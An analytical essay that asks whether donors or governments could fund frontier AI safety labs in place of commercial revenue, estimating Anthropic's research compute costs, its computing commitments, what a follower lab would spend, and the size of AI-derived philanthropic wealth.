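# Could philanthropic or public funding replace commercial revenue for frontier AI safety labs?

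## What commercial revenue pays for and what replacing it would mean

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some frontier labs began with the aim of making advanced AI safe. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident it would go well. A safety lab is a frontier lab whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI safe, whether or not it fulfils that purpose.

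Both companies now sell their models to businesses and the public, and both raise money from investors who expect those sales to grow. Anyone who thinks this business diverts a safety lab from its purpose has to say who else would fund the lab. The possible sources are donors, endowments, governments, and funders who promise to award a prize or make a purchase if a lab achieves a specified result.

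### How a frontier lab spends and earns

A frontier AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, the lab feeds it text, code and images, measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The lab repeats this for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks correctly.

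Labs buy so much computing because more of it has so far reliably produced more capable models. In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders developed "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves predictably as models get larger and train on more data. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that the computing used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that training a leading system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope.

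Labs use research compute to run experiments and train models, including models they never release, and inference compute to run finished models, mostly for customers. A lab without customers would need much less inference compute, so a funder replacing commercial revenue would not have to match it dollar for dollar.

Anthropic's sales roughly cover its running costs, according to the accounts it published in the autumn of 2026, before it sold shares to the public. In the three months to 30 September 2026, the company took in $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used over the first half of the year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

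Investors have given Anthropic far more money than it has needed so far. They put in $65 billion in May 2026, and the share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Between those dates, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

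The company holds so much cash because of what it has promised to buy. By early November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, spread over roughly two decades, according to the amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nearly all of this is for computing and infrastructure. The company has only a small part of the money so far, and the rest has to come from future customers or investors.

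Commercial revenue is money from selling access to models or products built on them. Investment is a separate source of money, but it depends on the same customers because investors buy shares expecting sales. A lab that gave up its customers would therefore lose most of its investors too, and philanthropic or public funding would have to replace both revenue and investment.

### The worry about product pressure, and the labs' reply

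Product pressure is the push to release, price and prioritise models so as to satisfy customers and investors. It can arise even if nobody at the lab is greedy or careless. A lab signs for computing years ahead because long contracts are cheaper. Tully counted seven such deals in Anthropic's prospectus, worth $630 billion in total, and the company cannot cancel 70 per cent of that by value. Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of the supply agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that a missed obligation could set off defaults elsewhere. Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, so its income could shrink within months while its bills run for years.

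In that position a lab has to answer quickly when a rival releases a better or cheaper model. Each extra month of testing before a release gives customers more time to leave. Chips used for safety experiments can't serve paying users, and chips are scarce. Rijo reported that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that cost significantly more than its long contracts. Competition also weakens promises to stop at some level of danger, which are easy to keep while that level is far off but hard to keep once it is reached.

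Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus. It says that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that their abilities may advance faster than the matching safety measures. It also lists the risk that employees who joined for the safety mission will decide the company no longer lives up to it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz drew harsher conclusions from the same document. He concluded that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it is telling investors it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.

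Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for that kind of acceleration. On 2 November 2026 the company told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. The business plan therefore aims for acceleration that the safety policy treats as grounds for extra precautions.

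This evidence needs some caution, because lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to forestall lawsuits and include nearly everything that could go wrong. The passages show that the pressure exists and that Anthropic knows of it, but not that the pressure has determined any particular release. The company has also limited what shareholders can do. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges the directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders cannot vote the founders out, but they can still sell their shares, and a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments has good reason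 to care about the share price when it next raises money.

Safety labs reply that revenue pays for a place at the frontier, and that safety research and influence matter most there. Anthropic made the case for research in 2023. It argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some of the differences appear suddenly, and that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human ability, which would make them impossible to study in advance on smaller models. Anthropic also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, it said, convincing evidence will probably have to come from experiments on them.

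*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls commercial success "central to our mission" because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. It describes Anthropic's approach as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety.

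Anthropic, which makes this argument, has a great deal to gain from it, though that does not make it wrong. The research part of the argument supports working on frontier models, and it would hold just as well if a foundation or a government paid for them. Anthropic came close to separating such research from sales when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Influence is harder to separate from sales, because a company's influence on policy presumably depends partly on its size in the market.

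Anthropic also acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated work at the frontier can hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier. The amount of funding needed to replace commercial revenue depends greatly on how far behind is too far.

### Three meanings of "replace"

People who ask whether other money could replace commercial revenue may have quite different projects in mind.

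The most expensive option is a lab that keeps pace with the leading labs' models without needing to sell its own. Its funder would have to provide more money whenever competitors raised more capital and bought more chips. The lab would be free of product pressure but would still have to compete on capability. If Anthropic thinks that slowing down alone does no good, a donor-funded lab determined to keep pace would have the same reason not to slow down.

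A follower is a lab whose models trail the leaders' by a year or so. It can wait for computing to get cheaper and for others to find out which methods work, so it should cost a fraction of what the leaders spend, though how small a fraction is an empirical question. Its researchers would study systems about as capable as those the public used a year earlier. If Anthropic is right that models can change suddenly with scale, the researchers would meet some dangers only after the leaders had released the models that pose them. A follower would also have less influence on the norms the leading companies agree on.

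The remaining possibility is a single public project that replaces the competing companies. Governments would have to buy the companies out, absorb them, or forbid them to train models beyond some level, and rival countries would have to join or accept similar limits. With no competitors to match, the project could choose its own pace, which would determine its budget. Legal authority and international agreement would probably be harder to obtain than money. People use the phrase "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, for several proposals for a large AI laboratory that governments would fund jointly. The phrase can therefore mean either a single project of this kind or a joint laboratory that competes with the existing companies without replacing them.

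An argument for one of these projects can count against another. If safety research needs the newest models, that supports funding a lab that keeps pace with the leaders and weakens the case for one that stays behind them. If the race is the main danger, another well-funded competitor could make matters worse, even if it didn't depend on commercial revenue.

### Stocks, flows and forms of payment

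Comparisons between rich people's fortunes and a lab's costs often go wrong because they compare a total sum with a yearly expense. An endowment is a stock of assets that funds an organisation over many years, and the payout rate is the share spent each year. At a payout rate of 5 per cent, a $200 billion endowment supports $10 billion a year, more or less indefinitely if the investments earn 5 per cent after inflation. A donor willing to use up the whole sum in ten years could spend about $25 billion a year at the same return.

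This arithmetic no longer holds if costs grow. If annual costs start at $10 billion and double each year, the same $200 billion, still earning 5 per cent, runs out in the fifth year. Doubling is a severe assumption for most organisations, but not obviously for a frontier lab. Anthropic's operating expenses rose by about two thirds in a single quarter of 2026, partly to serve more customers.

Pledges of shares raise a further difficulty because their eventual value and timing are uncertain. CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares touched $114.99 on 19 November 2026, their first day of public trading, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, but were near $95 by early afternoon. That fall would have cut the value of a planned gift of shares by about 17 per cent in a few hours. Large holders can also push the price down by selling quickly.

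The form of a payment matters as well as its size, because each form gives the funder a different hold on the lab:

- **Grants** are gifts for a purpose. The funder gets no ownership and expects no repayment, but it can attach conditions and can decline to renew.
- **Equity** is a share of ownership. The investor expects the share to gain value, which normally means that the lab must one day earn profits. Anthropic's structure shows that a company can sell equity and keep most of the votes. It cannot sell equity to ordinary investors and do away with their hope of a return.
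- **Contracts** pay for specified work. If a government buys access to a model, it is a customer and its money is commercial revenue. If it pays for safety experiments whose results it will publish, the lab has no product to sell, though it still has a client to please.
- **Pull funding** is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only when someone delivers a stated result. Prizes work this way. So does an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a set standard. The lab must finance the work until it succeeds, and for a frontier lab that probably means going back to investors.

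### Four tests for a replacement

The first test is whether there is enough money, which depends on what the lab is trying to do. An amount that would comfortably support a lab that follows the leaders may be tiny compared with the cost of keeping up with them.

The money must also last. Suppliers of chips and data centres want multi-year commitments, and a lab that cannot make them pays the higher short-term price or goes without. A three-year grant or a budget that a legislature votes on each year is a weak basis for a ten-year lease, even when the yearly amount is generous.

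A replacement for commercial revenue must also provide what customers now supply besides money. Customers use models in ways their makers did not foresee, and some of those uses are abusive. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, according to Nolan. A lab that served no one would avoid enabling such abuse, but it would also see less of how people attempt it. It would need another source of that information and another way to gain the influence that Anthropic attributes to its commercial success.

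The last test is **freedom from capture**, meaning that no funder, or interest close to it, steers the organisation away from its stated purpose. Anthropic's dispute with the United States government suggests what a public funder could do. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order for the whole federal government to stop using the company's models. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully. A divided appeals panel let the designation stand in September, and Anthropic is asking the full court to rehear the case. The company had other buyers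 throughout, and its revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter. A lab that depended on the federal budget would have had to give way or find a new funder.

Commercial revenue doesn't guarantee independence either, so a new funder should be compared fairly with the existing ones. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it for users.

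## What a frontier lab spends in a year, with and without customers

Computing is a frontier lab's largest cost. A donor or government funding a lab with no customers would still have to pay for staff and the computing used for research. Anthropic disclosed enough in its October 2026 prospectus and the November amendment to estimate that amount roughly, and the estimate can be checked against press reports of OpenAI's accounts.

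### Where the money goes

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the second quarter, it spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion. Computing spending rose to $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that computing took 58 per cent of revenue that quarter, up from just under half the quarter before.

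Anthropic's other operating expenses came to about $7.7 billion in the third quarter. Judging by the adjusted profit in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), roughly $3 billion of that was non-cash, made up of a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity and other charges, mostly pay in shares. That left about $4.6 billion for sales, offices, the salaries of some 5,300 employees and everything else.

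A quarter's total does not separate spending on research from spending on serving customers, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, separated them for 2025. It put Anthropic's expenses for the year at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference compute, and $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs. The inference compute figure is an estimate. Anthropic reportedly kept 40 per cent of its $4.5 billion revenue after paying to serve its customers, which implies that serving them cost the other 60 per cent.

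These numbers began as company projections that reached the press late in 2025, but the prospectus gives some support to the total. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025, which would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a plausible amount for a company growing that fast.

OpenAI is larger and loses more. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI paid close to half of that $34 billion to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, which is consistent with press reports of $16 billion in cloud computing spending that year. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users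 explorer* (2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

### Why the final training run is a small part of research compute

Public discussion of AI costs often focuses on the cost of training a particular model. That figure normally covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data, and rehearse parts of the run to reduce the chance of an expensive failure. They also train models that the company never releases.

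The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Reporters learned from documents OpenAI had shown to investors that it was spending $3 billion that year on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded a $1 billion charge for research computing, the cost of which it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and spent $5 billion on research and training together.

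Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At $2 per chip-hour, running 60,000 chips for 120 days would cost about $346 million. Epoch's estimate for all the final runs together was roughly $500 million, a tenth of research spending.

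Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, with wide error bars. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does, so their share of the calculations is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the spending.

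A funder who budgeted for a frontier lab by adding up the reported costs of well-known models would cover perhaps a tenth of what its research needs, because the rest goes to working out which training runs are worth doing.

### Taking the customers away

The simplest way to estimate what a lab with no customers would spend is to take a leading lab's computing bill and subtract the part that serves customers. In 2025 research took $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion Anthropic spent on computing, or about 60 per cent. In November 2026 Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, multiplied the company's third-quarter bill by four to get close to $40 billion a year. At the 2025 share, research would take about $24 billion of that.

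The 2025 share may be out of date, but the prospectus includes figures for 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That is 27 per cent of the computing bill for those months. Downing (2026) put the share at less than a third in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If customers used 27 to 33 per cent, the rest would cost $27 billion to $29 billion at the third-quarter rate. Some of that is not research, because Anthropic's staff also use Claude for ordinary work. Even so, the research share seems to have risen since 2025.

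The research share could have fallen again in the summer. The third-quarter bill included $5.0 billion of short-term computing, and Anthropic may have rented much of it to keep up with demand. If customers used all of the short-term computing and no other computing, just under half of the bill went to research. Each change of ten percentage points in the research share changes the estimate by $4 billion.

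| Research share of computing | Where the share comes from | Research compute per year, at a total of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | Customers used exactly the short-term computing of the third quarter of 2026 | about $20 billion |
| 50% | OpenAI's split in 2025 | $20 billion |
| 60% | Anthropic's split in 2025 | $24 billion |
| 67% | Customers used a third | $27 billion |
| 73% | Cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 | $29 billion |

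OpenAI's plans imply a similar figure. If it again uses half of its computing for research, $25 billion of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026 will go to research. So $24 billion is a reasonable central estimate for a lab that wants to match the leaders' research at the end of 2026. It may be a little high for a lab with no customers, which could plan its needs further ahead and avoid the premium on short-term computing.

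There is also reason to expect the research share to rise. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. AI assistants in effect multiply labour, so a lab that has them gains more from each extra chip and has good reason to buy more. The exponents are only a guess, but the argument holds for any model in which more research labour makes extra compute more useful.

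The $24 billion covers only computing. Kahn put Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.7 billion, which is more than the company's entire computing bill for the period, so it must include pay and other costs. If Kahn's figure for serving customers is right, at most $6.5 billion of it went to computing. That leaves at least $3.2 billion for researchers and their other expenses, or more than $6 billion over a full year. Adding this would bring the cost of the whole research operation to roughly $30 billion to $35 billion a year. Researchers receive part of their pay in shares, which a lab without investors could not offer in the same way.

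Very little of this computing goes to safety research. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that labs should disclose and includes a sample of Anthropic's own. Safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and the share depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. At that share, safety work would account for about $1.4 billion a year of the $24 billion.

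A funder could find $1.4 billion far more easily than $24 billion. But Anthropic's safety researchers study models built with the other 94 per cent of the research compute. An independent lab would have to build such models itself or persuade a company to let it work on its models, including those not yet on sale.

### How fast the bill grows

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. By You's estimate, its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The accounts show similar growth for Anthropic, which spent $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as in the same months of 2025.

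If that continued, a research bill of $24 billion would become $96 billion after one year, $384 billion after two and more than $1.5 trillion after three. World capital spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or nearly 1 per cent of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One lab's research can't cost more than $1 trillion a year three years from now unless AI has made the world economy much larger.

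The leading labs have grown so fast because they started with a small share of the world's computing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, so they could take capacity from other users while the total also grew. If they hold 20 per cent and quadruple their computing each year while the world's supply triples, their share will grow by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

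The industry is already falling short of a fourfold pace. Josh You calculated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By June 2026, the five largest American builders of data centres were also on course to spend more on them in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. They can borrow to spend more, but they can't keep borrowing at an ever faster rate.

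Leading labs would keep advancing even if their spending slowed, because chips improve, data centres built earlier keep running, and researchers find ways to do more with the same equipment. A rival with a flat budget could therefore still fall behind. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If growth in the leaders' research spending slowed to that rate, $24 billion would become about $41 billion after one year and $69 billion after two. Even at that slower rate, a donor who promised $24 billion a year in December 2026 would be paying for about a third of a leading research programme by the end of 2028.

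### Promises to buy computing

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because the company left the total blank in its October prospectus and people added up different sets of contracts.

Tully's $630 billion covered seven agreements for cloud services and leased equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of computing deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. That sum excludes $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to equip data centres for its own use. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz rounded the total to roughly $800 billion. The $630 billion and $800 billion figures probably differ because they include different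 leases and open-ended contracts, so neither is necessarily wrong.

Anthropic's official total of $895.4 billion, from the November amendment, includes deals signed after September but omits another $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay under contracts with no fixed price. OpenAI's commitments are on the same scale. In September, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited figures from *The Information* of $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic.

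These totals are spread over multiple years. EconoTimes reported that about $447.5 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of some $105 billion a year, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The company owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, well above the $40 billion a year it was spending in the third quarter but well below the $160 billion that fourfold growth would require. Anthropic will sign more contracts and can rent more capacity at short notice, so it will probably spend more than $69.8 billion in those twelve months.

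Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion of Tully's $630 billion. In the November figures, the firm part is larger, at $682 billion. That excludes about $213.8 billion for arrangements that Anthropic has a right to end or that begin only if certain conditions are met.

If Anthropic closed its business tomorrow and asked donors to support its research, it would no longer need the chips that serve customers but would still have to pay for most of them. It might rent them out, as SpaceX did when it let Anthropic use a data centre built for SpaceX's own AI models. But Anthropic would have to find renters for an enormous amount of equipment at once, probably at a poor price. The $24 billion estimate excludes contracts for customers' computing, which anyone funding the conversion of an existing company would also have to deal with.

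Under long contracts, other people put up the money for a lab's equipment, an advantage that a lab without customers would want to keep. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, in which investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits when more of these systems are sold, has also promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

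Lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on the largest Broadcom-backed portion of the debt and 8.5 per cent on the portion without Broadcom's backing. Some of that gap exists because holders of the unbacked debt are repaid last, but a guarantor clearly lowers the rate too. Anthropic announced the wider building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, so the lenders were relying on customers it did not yet have.

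A lab with no prospect of customers would have to convince lenders in some other way that it would pay rent for five years. A foundation with enough assets could promise to pay, and so could a government if its legislature authorised the whole sum in advance. Without such a promise, the lab's computing would probably cost more than the $24 billion estimate assumes.

### What it costs to follow

A lab that stays behind the leaders needs much less. MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish detailed accounts. By Epoch's tally, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first six. Their revenues were $53 million and $27 million. Both companies therefore funded most of their research with investors' money.

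Denain and Wu put research compute spending at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a twelve-month period ending in 2025. Those amounts are about 3 and 4 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on it in 2024.

Followers can spend less because the leaders have already paid for the failed experiments. Some of the leaders' methods appear in publications and others spread as rumours. A follower can study how a released model behaves and work out how its makers built it. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible saves a follower months, because it can drop other directions and concentrate on that one.

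If this explanation is right, followers should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs and a smaller share for experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, with 23 per cent going to final runs compared with OpenAI's 10 per cent. But Z.ai's share is 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's also falls to about 12 per cent if a single family of video models is excluded. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. The accounts show that these companies spent a small fraction of a leader's budget, but not how much they saved by copying and how much by attempting less.

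A fair working estimate for a safety lab that wants to stay about a year behind the leaders is $1 billion to $2 billion a year for computing, plus staff. Anthropic's research compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025, and a follower that repeated all of it, dead ends included, would pay about that much, which is a cautious upper figure. If the follower needed only the final runs, and these were a tenth of the total, as at OpenAI, it would pay about $400 million. The real cost should lie between the two. The Chinese companies spent about 3 to 4 per cent of what OpenAI did in 2024, and the same share of a leader's $24 billion is $700 million to $1 billion. Z.ai spent more heavily in the first half of 2025, at a rate equal to about 9 per cent of Anthropic's research compute that year, and 9 per cent of $24 billion is a little over $2 billion.

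This bill is growing as well. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in its twelve months, $183 million of it in the second six. A lab that stays a constant distance behind the leaders must raise its spending about as fast as they do, though from a much lower base. It also can't count on waiting for computing to get cheaper. Chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 30 per cent a year, but the hourly cost of renting them rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because the leading labs were buying so much.

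The savings also depend partly on whether the leading labs tolerate others training on their models' outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of drawing more than 13 million exchanges out of Claude to train on them. A safety lab that depended on goodwill from governments and other researchers could hardly do the same without permission. It would have to negotiate for access to the leaders' models or pay for more of its own experiments, which would push its costs towards the upper end of the range.

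## How philanthropic wealth compares with that bill

On paper, the AI boom has created enough charitable wealth to pay a leading lab's research computing bill, about $24 billion a year, for more than a decade. Nearly all of it is in OpenAI and Anthropic shares, and charities have received very little of it so far.

### What large donors give now

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to a TechCrunch count that Canelakes (2026) cites in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. A $24 billion bill would take about 4 per cent of that. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, puts the Gates Foundation's spending at about $9 billion a year in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). No other philanthropy in the country spends as much, and the bill is nearly three times that amount.

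Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The money goes to global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI safety, which Coefficient has supported for about ten years. In November 2025 it granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety organisation it helped to start. The grant was large for the field, but it would fund a research programme that spends $24 billion a year for only about 13 hours.

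There is no agreed yearly total for philanthropic spending on AI safety, but it is probably below the $2 billion that Coefficient gives to all its causes. For comparison, Anthropic's safety work uses perhaps $1.4 billion of computing a year.

### The wealth in OpenAI and Anthropic shares

The largest pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its stake was worth about $167 billion on 31 December 2025, according to a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's breakdown of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

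The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets. That rate is a little unfair, because OpenAI did not finish the restructuring that created the foundation's stake until October. The foundation has since increased its giving, approving $1 billion of grants and paying out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing.

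Anthropic's charitable wealth has several owners, including its seven founders, who hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. In October 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79.4 billion, using the price from the last private funding round. At the $83 price of the November share sale, it was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). By 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64, it was worth about $118 billion. The higher share price had increased the pledge's value by half in four weeks.

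The company also put 846.8 million of its own shares, 5 per cent of the total, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic owns the fund outright, and its board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time the share price rises 50 per cent above a set level.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a separate donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at about $95 a share.

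| Pool | Value | Date of value | What it consists of | Payments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | 31 December 2025 | Shares and rights to shares in OpenAI | $41 million in 2025; several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026 |
| Anthropic founders | $118 billion | 23 November 2026 | A revocable pledge of shares | Timing and recipients undecided |
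| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | 23 November 2026 | Shares in a company subsidiary | No timetable announced |
| Anthropic employees and company match | $70 billion | 23 November 2026 | Pledged shares and matching shares | Most shares not yet free to sell or give |

These pools add up to about $430 billion, almost none of it in cash. The OpenAI figure is nearly a year old and probably too low, because investors have since valued the company more highly.

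### Ransohoff's estimate and the dispute over giving rates

Ransohoff's essay, published in May 2026, started much of the public discussion about this money. It counted about $370 billion in philanthropic assets from three sources:

- **The OpenAI Foundation:** 26 per cent of a company then valued at $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- **Anthropic's founders:** 80 per cent of an assumed 13 per cent stake in a company valued at $900 billion, or about $90 billion.
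- **Anthropic's employees:** about $60 billion, scaled up from an estimate that someone had made at a lower valuation.

Anthropic's later filings suggest that the founders' stake is smaller than the 13 per cent used in the second item. If 846.8 million shares are 5 per cent of the company, the founders' 1.69 billion are about 10 per cent. But the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so the pledge was still worth more than Ransohoff had assumed. Ransohoff's estimate also predates the Public Benefit Fund. The $370 billion is therefore, if anything, low for late 2026.

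Ransohoff then assumed that the holders would want to spend 10 per cent of these assets a year, or $37 billion. Ransohoff defends that rate by noting that foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds pay out 20 to 25 per cent. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity into which a donor puts money or shares, taking the tax deduction at once and recommending grants later. If valuations doubled and the donors raised their rate to 15 per cent, the yearly sum would be around $100 billion. Ransohoff describes these sums as intended spending and expects donors to spend less if they do not find enough projects they like.

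Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, challenged the 10 per cent figure in July 2026 in the Asterisk magazine discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?* He argued that in two earlier waves of new American wealth, even the rich gave at a fairly flat rate of about 1 or 1.5 per cent a year, despite public campaigns urging them to give more. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion a year, or 15 to 23 per cent of the $24 billion bill.

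Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, had said at the start of the same discussion that 10 per cent was "not a crazy assumption", though very uncertain. The main reason to expect faster giving is that donors who think AI will transform the world within ten years have little incentive to build foundations that last a century. Reich accepted this and thought Ransohoff's estimate might be far too low or far too high. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whom Pollard interviewed, also expects more urgency from AI donors, but noted that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, is more dismissive. It cites similar excitement in the past over the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, and over the billions in donor-advised funds.

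The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. Reich's seems to describe how much of their wealth rich people give away, while Ransohoff's describes how quickly money already set aside for charity gets spent. Reich's lower rate applies better to Anthropic's founders, who still own their shares, than to the OpenAI Foundation, which is already a charity.

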